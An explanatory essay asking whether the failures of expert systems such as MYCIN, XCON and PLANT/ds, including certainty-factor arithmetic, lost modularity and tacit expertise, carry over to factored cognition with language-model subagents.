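# Does the expert-systems precedent apply to task decomposition with language-model subagents?

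## What were expert systems, and what is factored cognition?

An expert system is a computer program that applies hand-written if-then rules, taken from specialists, to new cases. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s for jobs such as working out the structure of molecules and choosing antibiotics, and companies tried to build an industry around them in the 1980s. Factored cognition, a much newer idea, means solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent subtasks, which people or language models complete without seeing the whole problem.

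Both approaches cut expert work into explicit pieces. Expert systems fell well short of what their backers hoped, largely because their knowledge was slow to enter and hard to keep correct. An obvious worry is that factored cognition will stall for the same reasons. The usual reply is that learned models now handle the pieces, so nobody has to write the knowledge down.

### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It came after DENDRAL, a Stanford chemistry program that King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, identifies as the first expert system, but MYCIN is the standard example. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, wrote in a foreword to the project's history that MYCIN had every feature that later became a cliché of the field.

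MYCIN's rule 36 is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then it is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 for how firmly to believe the conclusion. Van Melle writes in *The Structure of the MYCIN System* that the designers meant each rule to be a single, modular chunk of medical knowledge, and that the collection grew to about 500 rules.

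That collection is the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, selects which rules to use and when. It starts from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and fetches every rule with a conclusion about that goal. Suppose it reaches rule 36, which depends on whether the organism needs oxygen, and the record lacks that information. Finding it becomes a subgoal, and the engine fetches the rules that conclude something about oxygen. If those rules don't provide an answer, the program prompts the physician for one, and if the physician can't answer, the engine drops rule 36. A consultation is therefore a tree of subgoals with laboratory results and typed answers at the bottom.

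The engine contains no medical knowledge, so engineers could reuse it with a different set of rules. Edward Feigenbaum, in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), describes how his Stanford group did this to make PUFF, a program that diagnoses lung disorders from breathing tests. All of PUFF's knowledge about lungs was in 55 rules, which took under 50 hours with the specialist and under 20 person-weeks of engineering to develop. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with expert diagnoses between about 90% and 100% of the time.

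Knowledge engineers turned specialists' answers into rules. On MYCIN, a medical expert would state a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer would convert it into code. Feigenbaum thought this was difficult because much of what specialists use is guesswork and good practice that no textbook records, and they can't explain it because they know more than they realize. He still thought a patient interviewer could draw it out by taking the expert through many specific problems.

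In the same paper, Feigenbaum wrote that the group had built Meta-DENDRAL, a program that inferred chemical rules from laboratory data, because acquiring domain knowledge "was the bottleneck problem" in building applied systems. The phrase stuck, and the slow and expensive work of getting expertise into an expert system and keeping it correct became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The paper therefore introduced the problem alongside an attempt to get round it by machine learning. Meta-DENDRAL's rules rivalled those of the collaborating chemists, and for one family of molecules whose theory the chemists had not finished, it found rules good enough to publish in a chemistry journal.

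Tom Gruber, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the bottleneck in the 1980s, argues in *Knowledge Acquisition* that it was the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous. Businesses preferred relational databases, he says, because tables of facts were far easier to build and maintain. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reprints a 1985 forecast that expert-system revenue would grow about two-hundredfold between 1981 and 1990. By 2000, most of the companies that had sold the tools no longer existed. Gaines does not call this a plain failure, since ordinary business software had absorbed many of the techniques, and a fermentation plant at the drug company Eli Lilly was running an expert system that saved one specialist 40 hours a month. PUFF's 50 hours also suggest that the effort required varied a good deal with the domain, since one laboratory's breathing tests are a much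 smaller subject than a business.

### A question split into a tree

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, did the most to develop factored cognition. Its introduction to the idea, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer questions. You could answer many more if, during that time, you could hand up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of subjective time. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Amplification means making an overseer more capable by letting them delegate subtasks to copies of a person or model. The overseer is the human or trusted process that splits the task, combines the answers and judges the result.

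The question MYCIN faced will do as an example. An overseer might split it like this:

- Which organism is most likely causing this patient's blood infection?
  - What did the laboratory find?
  - How did the bacteria probably enter the blood?
    - Has the patient had surgery recently?
    - Are there signs of a urinary infection?
  - Is anything weakening the patient's defences?

Each question goes to a different worker, who sees little beyond that question and the answers to any sub-questions. In the version Ought (2018) described in a talk, workers have separate workspaces and short time limits, such as 15 minutes, so that nobody builds up understanding that isn't written down. They can pass along pointers to large documents, such as a patient's whole chart, without copying them into the question. Workers pass their answers back up until the one at the top can answer the original question.

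The copies can also delegate to copies of their own. The idealised end of that process is HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH", a tree of people who each answer a question by delegating to further copies of themselves. Nobody could run the whole tree, since even two rounds of delegation with Ought's 100 assistants need 10,101 workspaces, or about 2,500 hours of work at 15 minutes each. The proposed solution is distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce directly what the amplified overseer produced step by step. That faster model then becomes the assistant in the next round. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed this cycle as a route to safe and capable AI. The distilled model copies the tree's answers but may reach them in a quite different way.

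Many current AI systems use the tree without the distillation. King describes scientific agents that break a goal into subtasks and divide them among components for work such as planning, literature search, coding and criticism. In such a system, a subagent is a language-model instance with one subtask and a limited view of the whole. The orchestrator is the model or program that chooses the subtasks and assigns them. In a handoff, one agent passes a summary or an answer to another, and information can get lost.

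Factored cognition clearly resembles MYCIN. Lecture slides from MIT list, as one achievement of rule-based systems, that knowledge can take the form of "mostly independent rules", and Ought defines factored cognition by "mostly independent tasks". Ought knew about the resemblance. The 2018 talk describes the project as trying to succeed where "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI) failed, referring to the tradition of hand-written symbols and rules that includes expert systems.

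### The precedent argument and the escape argument

Put as premises, the argument from precedent is this:

1. A system built by decomposition can do expert work only as far as somebody sets out the expertise in explicit pieces.
2. Experts cannot set out a large part of their expertise in that form, however patient the interviewer.
3. Systems that learn whole tasks from examples do not need anybody to set it out.
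4. Therefore decomposed systems will stay behind, wherever the unstated part matters.

PUFF illustrates the first premise, since the program contained no knowledge about lungs beyond its 55 rules. The second premise is stronger than anything Feigenbaum believed. Whether it is true depends on how much expertise is tacit knowledge, which a person or model can use but cannot fully state, and on whether careful questioning can bring that knowledge out. Ought more or less granted the third premise in 2018, when it said that a big part of AI's appeal over traditional programming is that you don't have to specify how to solve the problem.

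The escape argument has the same shape:

1. When learned models answer the subtasks, people need to make explicit only the top of the tree, that is, the first few questions and the way their answers combine.
2. Below that level the models use skills they picked up from data, which nobody has to state.
3. People can state the top of the tree well enough, perhaps with a model's help.
4. Therefore the inability of experts to state the rest does not hold a decomposed system back.

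In the infection example, MYCIN needed a rule or a typed reply to determine how the bacteria got in. A language model can read the chart and offer a judgement without anyone having written down how to make it.

A defender of the escape can accept everything the other side claims about inarticulate experts, because the defender disputes only the first premise of the precedent argument. But the escape still depends on people being able to state the top of the tree, and choosing good sub-questions may itself be a large part of what an expert is good at. Ought ran into this problem with language. It concedes in the talk that splitting the understanding of a sentence into tiny steps that barely draw on the worker's own grasp of the language is substantially harder than just understanding the sentence.

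That example also shows that the escape argument differs somewhat from the one Ought first gave. In the talk, Ought said the advantage over the old approach was computational. Its trees could require exponential amounts of computation because distillation would replace running them. This helps when search takes too long, but not when nobody can state the knowledge needed. Ought also expected the workers to do without most of their subject knowledge, since the aim was eventually to exceed human ability, so nearly every level of the tree would have to be explicit. The escape argument therefore fits a shallow tree of capable models much better than it fits the 2018 programme.

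A shallow tree, however, leaves more of the model's reasoning implicit, because the model solves the subproblems at the bottom without stating how. The 2022 primer version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents decomposition as a prerequisite for making a language model's reasoning explicit, so that people can supervise it more easily.

### Five parts of the bottleneck

Expert systems had at least five problems, although the term "bottleneck" suggests only one. A method that overcomes one of them may still be limited by another.

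Representation concerns what the notation can express. Van Melle admits that wanting a simple rule format sometimes conflicted with the many aspects of medical decision making. Subtasks written in ordinary language are far less restricted. Ought points out that its framework can in principle run any algorithm, so if it cannot solve a problem, the reason must be that short tasks never add up to finding the right program. The difficulty remains, but it now lies in finding the program rather than expressing it.

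Elicitation means getting knowledge into words. Stefik and Conway (1982) write in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* that the conventional method assumes that the knowledge exists and that one can find an expert able to articulate it. The textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* lists the lack of any human expert to interview as one cause of the bottleneck. Meta-DENDRAL kept the if-then notation but did without the interview, which shows that knowledge can be represented as rules without being elicited from an expert. To test factored cognition, Ought chose problems where elicitation should be most difficult, including fact-checking, where people seem to rely on heuristics they find hard to verbalise.

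When pieces interact, the right answer to one depends on the others. Two MYCIN rules concern a gram-negative rod in the blood. One, printed in Feigenbaum, points to *Pseudomonas* at strength 0.6 if the patient's defences are compromised. The other, in van Melle, points to *E. coli* at the same strength if the bacteria entered by the urinary tract and two further conditions hold. Some patients will fit both. Each rule looks reasonable alone, but how strongly to believe one surely depends on whether the other applies. The pair lacks semantic modularity, the property that a rule or answer stays correct whatever the other pieces are. The tree above has the same weakness if the worker on the laboratory findings has to name likely organisms without being told how the bacteria got in.

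Structure is the problem of deciding what the pieces are. The MIT slides present a rule much like MYCIN's as the right abstraction for the task, then raise the question of where it came from. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* says that MYCIN's rules left much structural and strategic knowledge implicit, along with the disease models that justified the rules. Feigenbaum warned that rules cannot represent modularity that the domain lacks, though he thought writing them was a good way to discover how modular the domain is. In a tree of subtasks, a person or a model has to choose the sub-questions. Ought's answer was to delegate that choice too, by making "What approach should we take?" the first sub-question.

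The last issue is maintenance, which means changing one piece without breaking others. Feigenbaum recalls that his group took up rules around 1967 for this reason, because new knowledge was accumulating in DENDRAL so fast that the program was about to become too rigid to change. Van Melle lists easy updating as the first advantage of MYCIN's rules, since one could add, delete or modify a rule without drastically affecting overall performance. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, however, says that knowledge left implicit makes a system harder to modify. A subagent has no list of rules to edit. Its builders can reword the question or replace the model, but then they must check whether the agents further up the tree can still use the answers.

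## Which failures came from writing knowledge as rules?

Van Melle's claim that MYCIN's rules were easy to update is true of the code, since the program keeps running after engineers add or delete a rule. But whether the remaining rules are still medically right depends largely on the number attached to each rule.

### How MYCIN combined its numbers

A certainty factor resembles a probability but measures a change in belief. The 0.6 on rule 36 means that the findings listed in the rule should raise a physician's belief in *Bacteroides* by that much, whatever the belief was before. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised the scheme in the mid-1970s. As the computer scientist David Heckerman explains in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, they wanted to avoid the simplest probabilistic method of the time, which assumed that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that the symptoms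 are independent of each other once the disease is known.

Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a Mr Holmes, whose neighbours phone to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Dr Watson is a practical joker, so the rule "if Watson calls, then the alarm is sounding" has a certainty factor of only 0.5. Mrs Gibbons is more reliable and her rule gets 0.9. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program adds their numbers and subtracts the product:

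0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

Another rule, "if the alarm is sounding, then there is a burglary", has a factor of 0.99. When the conclusion of one rule is the condition of the next, the program multiplies the factors, so the two calls together support burglary at 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. This takes little computation, the order of the evidence makes no difference, and the expert supplies only one number per rule.

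### Two kinds of modularity

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argued that researchers had been using "modular" for two properties. Syntactic modularity means that you can add or remove a rule without rewriting the others. Semantic modularity also requires each rule to stay correct when more facts are learned. "If two lines are parallel, they do not meet" has both properties, because no other fact about the lines can overturn it. Rules about uncertain matters are syntactically modular but rarely semantically modular.

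The formal version is short. How far evidence E should shift belief in a hypothesis H generally depends on what else you know, which we can call e. A MYCIN rule has room only for H and E. The program therefore assumes that

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

where CF is the certainty factor and ∅ means that nothing else is known. Buchanan and Shortliffe had already conceded, as Heckerman and Horvitz acknowledge, that many of MYCIN's rules don't satisfy this.

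It fails even for jelly beans. In Heckerman and Horvitz's *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, somebody hands you one of three opaque jars at random. One jar holds a white bean and a black bean, one holds two white beans and one holds two black beans. You draw a bean, look at it, put it back and draw again. Ordinary probability gives these chances for each jar:

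| Draws so far | Mixed jar | White jar | Black jar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| White | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Black, then black | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| White, then black | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right certainty factor for the rule "if the bean is black, then it is the mixed jar" depends on the earlier draws. On a first draw, a black bean leaves the probability of the mixed jar at 1/3, so the factor should be 0. After a white bean, a black one proves that the jar is mixed, so the factor should be 1. If the previous bean was also black, the factor should be negative.

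Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, made these figures exact by expressing certainty factors in terms of the likelihood ratio, λ. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the version that fits MYCIN's way of combining evidence, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 when it is smaller. The mixed jar yields a black bean half the time, and on the first draw the other two jars taken together do too, so λ is 1 and the factor is 0. After a white bean, the only alternative left is the white jar, which never yields a black bean, so λ is infinite and the factor is 1. After a black bean, the only alternative is the black jar, which always yields one, so λ is 1/2 and the factor is −0.5.

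"Not the mixed jar" means any of the other jars, and every draw changes their relative probabilities. For the same reason, single numbers cannot correctly combine two or more pieces of evidence whenever there are three or more possibilities and exactly one is true. MYCIN's central question, which organism this is, has far more than two possible answers.

You can represent the jars with rules if the conditions mention earlier draws. Heckerman and Horvitz needed six such rules for the mixed jar alone. If every jar gets one more white bean and one more black bean, covering a series of draws takes more rules than there are draws.

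### The burglar alarm

In a fuller version of the Holmes story, an earthquake can also set off the alarm, and the radio may report one. Heckerman gives the rule from the newscast to an earthquake a factor of 0.9998 and the rule from an earthquake to the alarm a factor of 0.95. Multiplying along the chain to burglary gives 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. Under these rules, news of an earthquake is as strong a sign of burglary as phone calls from both neighbours, when it should reassure Holmes.

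Heckerman and Horvitz give an example in which a neighbour phones about a burglar alarm. If there is no news of an earthquake, her call supports burglary with a strength of 0.8. If there is such news, the strength is only 0.1, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. These strengths convert to likelihood ratios of 5 and about 1.1, the factors by which the call multiplies the odds of a burglary. The rule "if the neighbour calls, then there is a burglary" can hold only one number, so it can't represent both cases.

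An obvious patch is a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, at −0.7, say. But that rule would also lower Holmes's belief in a burglary on days when nobody has called, and on those days an earthquake is no evidence about burglars at all. What does work is a separate rule for each combination of observations:

- Call and news of an earthquake: burglary, 0.1
- Call and no news: burglary, 0.8
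- No call and news of an earthquake: burglary, −0.01
- No call and no news: burglary, −0.05

The number of combinations doubles with every new observation. Suppose the radio is garbled and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from ten small clues, each present or absent. With the phone call, that makes 2^11, or 2,048, rules about burglary. If he then remembers that he played an April Fools' trick on this neighbour a year ago today, he needs 4,096.

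In *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty*, Horvitz and Heckerman found the same hidden assumption in INTERNIST-1, another influential medical expert system, as in MYCIN.

### Belief networks

The repair was to change the notation. A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram with a node for each uncertain fact and an arrow wherever one fact directly affects another. In Holmes's network, arrows run from burglary and earthquake to alarm, from earthquake to newscast, and from alarm to each phone call. Each node has a table of probabilities, with one row for every combination of the facts that point to it. Heckerman's table for the alarm has four rows:

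| Burglary | Earthquake | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.01 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.95 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.96 |

His network starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability of a burglary. A sounding alarm raises that to about 1 in 107, and a radio report of an earthquake, if there is also one, lowers it to about 1 in 1,250. Nobody had to write a rule for how the report changes the probability of a burglary when the alarm sounds, because the effect follows from the network's tables by the ordinary laws of probability.

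Leaving out an arrow from burglary to phone call means assuming that a burglary affects the call only by setting off the alarm, which would be wrong if the neighbour were the burglar. Missing arrows also make the network easier to maintain. To account for April Fools' Day, Holmes only has to add a node with one arrow to the phone call and redo the table for that call.

Belief networks also made experts' knowledge easier to collect. MYCIN's rules had to run from what a physician can observe to its hidden cause, but physicians are more comfortable estimating how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. The second estimate also depends on how common the disease and the alternative diagnoses are. A belief network lets physicians give estimates in whichever direction they prefer. Some of the difficulty of getting good numbers from specialists therefore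 came from using rules that required the harder estimate.

In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to invent. Researchers went on to build expert systems on probability, including Pathfinder, which helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) describe it in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*.

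Networks also have limits. A node's table doubles in length with each arrow into it, so an alarm with ten possible causes would need 1,024 rows, although Heckerman and Horvitz point to a method that can often calculate the combined rows from simpler ones. Wellman, Breese and Goldman (1992) add in *From knowledge bases to decision models* that fixed networks had proved not expressive enough for programs that must handle a broad range of situations. Someone still has to decide which facts get a node and where the arrows go.

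### The same alarm, given to subagents

Suppose an orchestrator splits Holmes's problem between two language-model subagents. It asks the first, "A neighbour reports that the alarm is sounding. How strongly does that suggest a burglary?" It asks the second to check the news. The alarm subagent replies 0.8, which is a good answer to the question as worded. The news subagent reports an earthquake. The correct figure is now 0.1, and the orchestrator can't calculate it from "0.8" and "yes, an earthquake".

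A more skilful alarm subagent would not help, because the same question, word for word, has two correct answers, and which one applies depends on a fact the subagent does not have access to. An orchestrator with knowledge of alarms could correct the figure itself, but it would then be redoing the subtask.

The orchestrator could instead tell the subagent about the earthquake before asking about the alarm, but it would have to identify in advance that an earthquake bears on the question. Or the subagent could return a conditional answer, such as "0.8, but 0.1 if there has been an earthquake". A language model may well do this unprompted, since it has probably learned from its training data that earthquakes set off alarms. This is an advantage over a MYCIN rule, which has no place for the exception. But if ten unseen yes-or-no facts all matter, a full conditional answer could need 1,024 versions,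 so the versions would multiply just as the rules did. The four-row table is a shorter reply, provided that the orchestrator can combine it with the other information.

Suppose the orchestrator gives each draw to a separate subagent. If it asks how strongly the bean suggests the mixed jar, the answers will be useless for the reasons above. If it instead asks how often each jar would yield that bean, the answers for the mixed, white and black jars are 1/2, 1 and 0 for a white bean, and 1/2, 0 and 1 for a black bean. These answers are correct whatever the other draws were, so the subagents can work in complete isolation. With one white and one black bean, the orchestrator multiplies the two answers for each jar, gets 1/4, 0 and 0, and concludes that the jar is mixed.

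The trouble with the jars came entirely from the notation, which allowed only a single verdict where three likelihoods were needed. In the alarm case, the notation left no room for an exception, a limit that ordinary language removes. The rest of the alarm problem comes from isolating the pieces. Someone has to know which facts outside the subtask affect its answer, and either supply them or ask for an answer that allows for them. However good the workers are, someone still has to do this, although a model that states exceptions unprompted makes it easier.

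Isolation can also hide where evidence came from. Heckerman gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died in the Chernobyl disaster, all based on one telephone interview. If three subagents read one report each and each rates its evidence at 0.6, MYCIN's formula combines the ratings into about 0.94. The combined rating should be no higher than 0.6, because all three reports repeat the same interview. Each subagent has judged its own document correctly, and the error appears only when the orchestrator combines the answers. To prevent it, the subagents would have to return their reports' sources along with their ratings, but a subagent that sees only one document may treat the source as a minor detail. These examples show that systems can lose information in handoffs even when every subagent does its own task perfectly, though experiments are needed to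 measure how much real systems lose.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN gave good advice despite its faulty arithmetic. Heckerman criticises certainty factors, but first notes that Shortliffe and Buchanan defended them by showing that the system performed as well as experts in the field. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and wrote *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, also says that MYCIN solved problems well.

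One likely reason is that the people who wrote the rules allowed for many interactions by hand. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes a rule that takes a certain rash as a sign of the bacterium *Neisseria*, unless the patient has leukaemia, which could explain the rash by itself. Another rule ignores the patient's age after a head injury, because the injury is a much stronger clue. Specialists can manage such exceptions as long as each rule needs only one or two.

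Clancey's complaint was that MYCIN's rules left out the reasons behind them. He was building GUIDON, a program to teach the rules to medical students, and one rule had puzzled him from the start: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but this appears nowhere in the rule or the rest of the knowledge base. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, but a physician who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child and the drug would only stain the teeth.

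MYCIN's strategy was just as hard to find. The program established that a patient had meningitis before it checked whether the meningitis was bacterial, but only because the rule authors had listed the conditions in that order. A rule about alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17, so that MYCIN doesn't ask the physician whether a child is an alcoholic, but this check is written like any other piece of medical evidence. Elsewhere the order meant nothing, because MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in the order engineers had entered them. A student watching the program could not have told which sequences were deliberate.

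This made the rules hard to change as well as to teach. Clancey's group had to spend many hours with the rules' original authors working out what the rules were for when it reorganised them into NEOMYCIN, a new system that kept strategy separate from medical facts.

The notation was partly to blame. It had no way to label the connection between two facts, so nothing in the knowledge base stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The people who wrote the rules also had not seen a need to write down their reasons. But Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or explained them so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. A better notation would have had a place for the reasons, but they would still have been hard to get.

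Making everything explicit is not always an improvement, either. A decade after his critique, Clancey pointed out in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that replacing a rule of thumb with the exact conditions for using it gives the program more to check and may keep it from applying the rule where it would have helped. He had also changed his mind about a fault he called concept broadening. In MYCIN, the term "significance" had gradually come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. Clancey had once thought a more principled notation would prevent this, but by 1993 he considered it an inherent part of how representations change.

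### XCON's rule changes

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) relied for years on XCON, a rule-based system that checked orders for its VAX computers, added missing parts and laid out the components in their cabinets. XCON's rules expressed definite constraints, such as the number of slots in a cabinet, so it did not have the problems with certainty factors.

*The Formative Years* describes how McDermott built the program, then called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University. The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules, took about three person-months to build and could configure simple orders. By the end of September it had about 750 rules, because special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. DEC then had six experts check its work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and all but two concerned details that human configurers did not work out at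 all. The experts thought the program would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses. DEC's several earlier attempts to automate the task with conventional software had all failed.

XCON's rule base had about 1,000 rules by the time DEC's own staff could maintain it, and 2,500 by the time Polit described it in *R1 And Beyond* in the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

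Much of this work had little to do with rules. DEC kept bringing out new components, and Polit says the company's staff continually modified XCON to accommodate them. Any program or person doing this job would have needed the new facts.

The rule notation is easier to blame for the growing difficulty of each change. When several rules fitted a situation, XCON's interpreter generally chose the most specific one, so adding a specialised rule could change when an older, more general rule took effect, even though nobody had edited the older rule. Each rule also belonged to a particular subtask and depended on what earlier subtasks had done. XCON's rules were instructions about what to do next, and the effect of an instruction depends on the others around it. They therefore lacked the modularity that Heckerman and Horvitz rightly attribute to rules stating facts known with certainty. In 1979,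 when XCON had only a few hundred rules that could interfere with one another, McDermott found new knowledge straightforward to add.

The notation also limited who could maintain an expert system. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of one. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over XCON. The company later trained more people through a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Someone who maintains a system of language-model subagents can write its instructions in English and skip most of that training, but will still have to update the prompts and skill files when the products change.

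## Which failures came from the nature of expertise?

In an experiment at the University of Illinois around 1980, researchers compared two sets of if-then rules for diagnosing the same soybean diseases. Plant pathologists stated one set, and a learning program derived the other from cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Because both sets were rules, a difference in their accuracy reflects how the knowledge was obtained more than it reflects the rule notation.

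### Stated rules and induced rules

The rules belonged to PLANT/ds, an expert system that Michalski, Davis and colleagues describe in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. It diagnosed 17 diseases from up to 41 features that users supplied, such as the month, the rainfall and the colour of any cankers on the stem.

The learning program's rules, called induced rules, were lists of conditions joined by "and" and "or". The pathologists' rules needed a richer notation, in which one condition could depend on another. For downy mildew, for example, the seeds should be abnormal and mouldy in September or October, but they are irrelevant in other months. The notation also divided symptoms into significant ones, which made up 80% of a rule's score, and confirmatory ones, which made up 20%.

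These were the results on 340 test cases:

| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease listed anywhere | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to rank the right disease first in 28.2% of cases, but they left it off the list in only 3.1%. So the pathologists had mostly named the right symptoms, and most of the errors came from how they weighted them. Checking whether the disease appears on a list of about three is a lenient test, but the induced rules' lists were almost as long.

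One of the group's worked examples shows how the weighing could go wrong. A plant in August has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It meets all the significant conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two confirmatory ones, so powdery mildew scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew grows on the lower surface, so the plant lacks that disease's most obvious sign. But it meets the other six significant conditions in the calculation, so downy mildew still scores 0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.79. PLANT/ds lists any disease within 0.2 of the top score, so it lists both.

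According to the group's account of the disease, if any significant condition is missing, the problem probably isn't downy mildew. Yet a missing condition lowers the score by only about 0.11, because the engineers chose to average the conditions. They also tried multiplying the conditions and scoring each list by its weakest condition. Both methods lower the score much more when a symptom is missing, but averaging worked better than either. Presumably real plants often lacked a symptom that the pathologists considered essential.

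The induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternative sets of conditions, one of which is just normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. A pathologist describing the disease would hardly leave out the purple colour. But the learning program was searching for whatever separated each disease from the others in its examples, and for some plants those three facts were enough.

### How far to trust the comparison

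The group tuned each rule set separately. A disease needed a score of at least 0.65 under the stated rules and 0.8 under the induced ones. When a rule offered alternative sets of conditions, the group used the highest score for the stated rules, but combined the scores for the induced rules with MYCIN's formula for certainty factors. If the group chose these settings on the 340 test cases, both results are somewhat too high. But each rule set had the settings that suited it best, so tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 26 percentage points.

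Pathologists also supplied the diagnoses from which the program learned. The experiment therefore shows that the pathologists' decisions contained knowledge that their stated rules left out. It can't show that the induced rules were better than the pathologists at diagnosing soybean diseases.

Errors in the data are a bigger worry. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) describes an analysis by Marion Edwards, who tried to reproduce the results from the version of the data that other researchers were using. She found 144 plants recorded as having a normal stem but also as having fallen over, and 39 recorded as having no stem cankers but given a canker colour. Most of the first group probably arose because somebody swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". The swap matters for this comparison because a learning program trained on the data will learn it, whereas a pathologist's rule will be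 marked wrong.

Edwards also found that the stated rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, although all ten cases in the data had above-normal rainfall. This could be a clerical error, and such errors would make the experts seem worse at stating their rules than they were. She could not reproduce the published results for even the simple stated rules, and suspected that the original experiment had used different data. But removing the contradictions raised the average rate at which the stated rules identified the right disease only from 82.9% to 83.0%.

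An earlier run of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Michie (1985) reports in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that rules obtained by interviewing the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were 83% accurate on 376 new cases, while the induced rules got only one case wrong. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his rules with the computer's help and reached 93%, but finally gave up and adopted the induced rules as his own reference material. Michie had a commercial interest in such results. Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction* discloses that he was a director of a company that sold rule-induction software. Jacobsen's ten-point improvement is evidence both for and against Michie's side, since more than half of the original gap disappeared once the expert could see where his rules failed.

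Medicine offers a test in which experts do not define the right answer. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15 and Its Testing Application*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues used records from 339 cancer patients whose primary tumour doctors had already located. Given the same kind of diagnostic data, four oncologists chose the correct location from 22 possibilities 42% of the time, and four internists 32%. Rules induced from 70% of the patients were correct for 41% of the rest, about the same as the oncologists.

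The same paper's breast cancer result is less informative, though it looks better. A tiny set of induced rules predicted whether the cancer would return with 68% accuracy, against 64% for five specialists. But about 70% of the patients in that dataset had no recurrence, so always predicting "no recurrence" would have been more accurate than either.

### Why the rules experts state fall short

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known explanation in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that we know more than we can tell. You can pick out a friend's face among thousands but can't say how, because you rely on its details while attending to the face as a whole. Polanyi thought people could still communicate some of this knowledge. He pointed out that police could get a description from a witness by offering a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features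 to choose from. But the witness still can't say how they match the pictures to their memory.

The diagnosed soybean plants, rather like the police pictures, let the pathologists express what they knew without having to describe it.

Feigenbaum was more hopeful about interviews because he thought experts still used rules they had forgotten. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote his comparison of expertise to tying shoelaces. A child has to think about each step, but after enough practice the knowledge is "compiled", in programmers' terms, and no longer needs attention.

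Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart rejected this. They argued that people begin with rules and stop using them as they gain skill. A novice driver changes gear at a set speed, and a more experienced one listens to the engine. A competent driver chooses a plan, such as slowing down for a bend, and worries about whether it is right. A proficient driver feels that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert simply slows down. By then, the brothers say, the expert has learned to tell apart thousands of kinds of situation and respond to each. If you ask for the rules, you make the expert go back to remembering what a teacher once said.

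Their evidence includes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add up numbers read out at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This shows that Kaplan could play well without much conscious analysis, but not that he used no rules, since Feigenbaum's compiled rules would not need conscious attention either.

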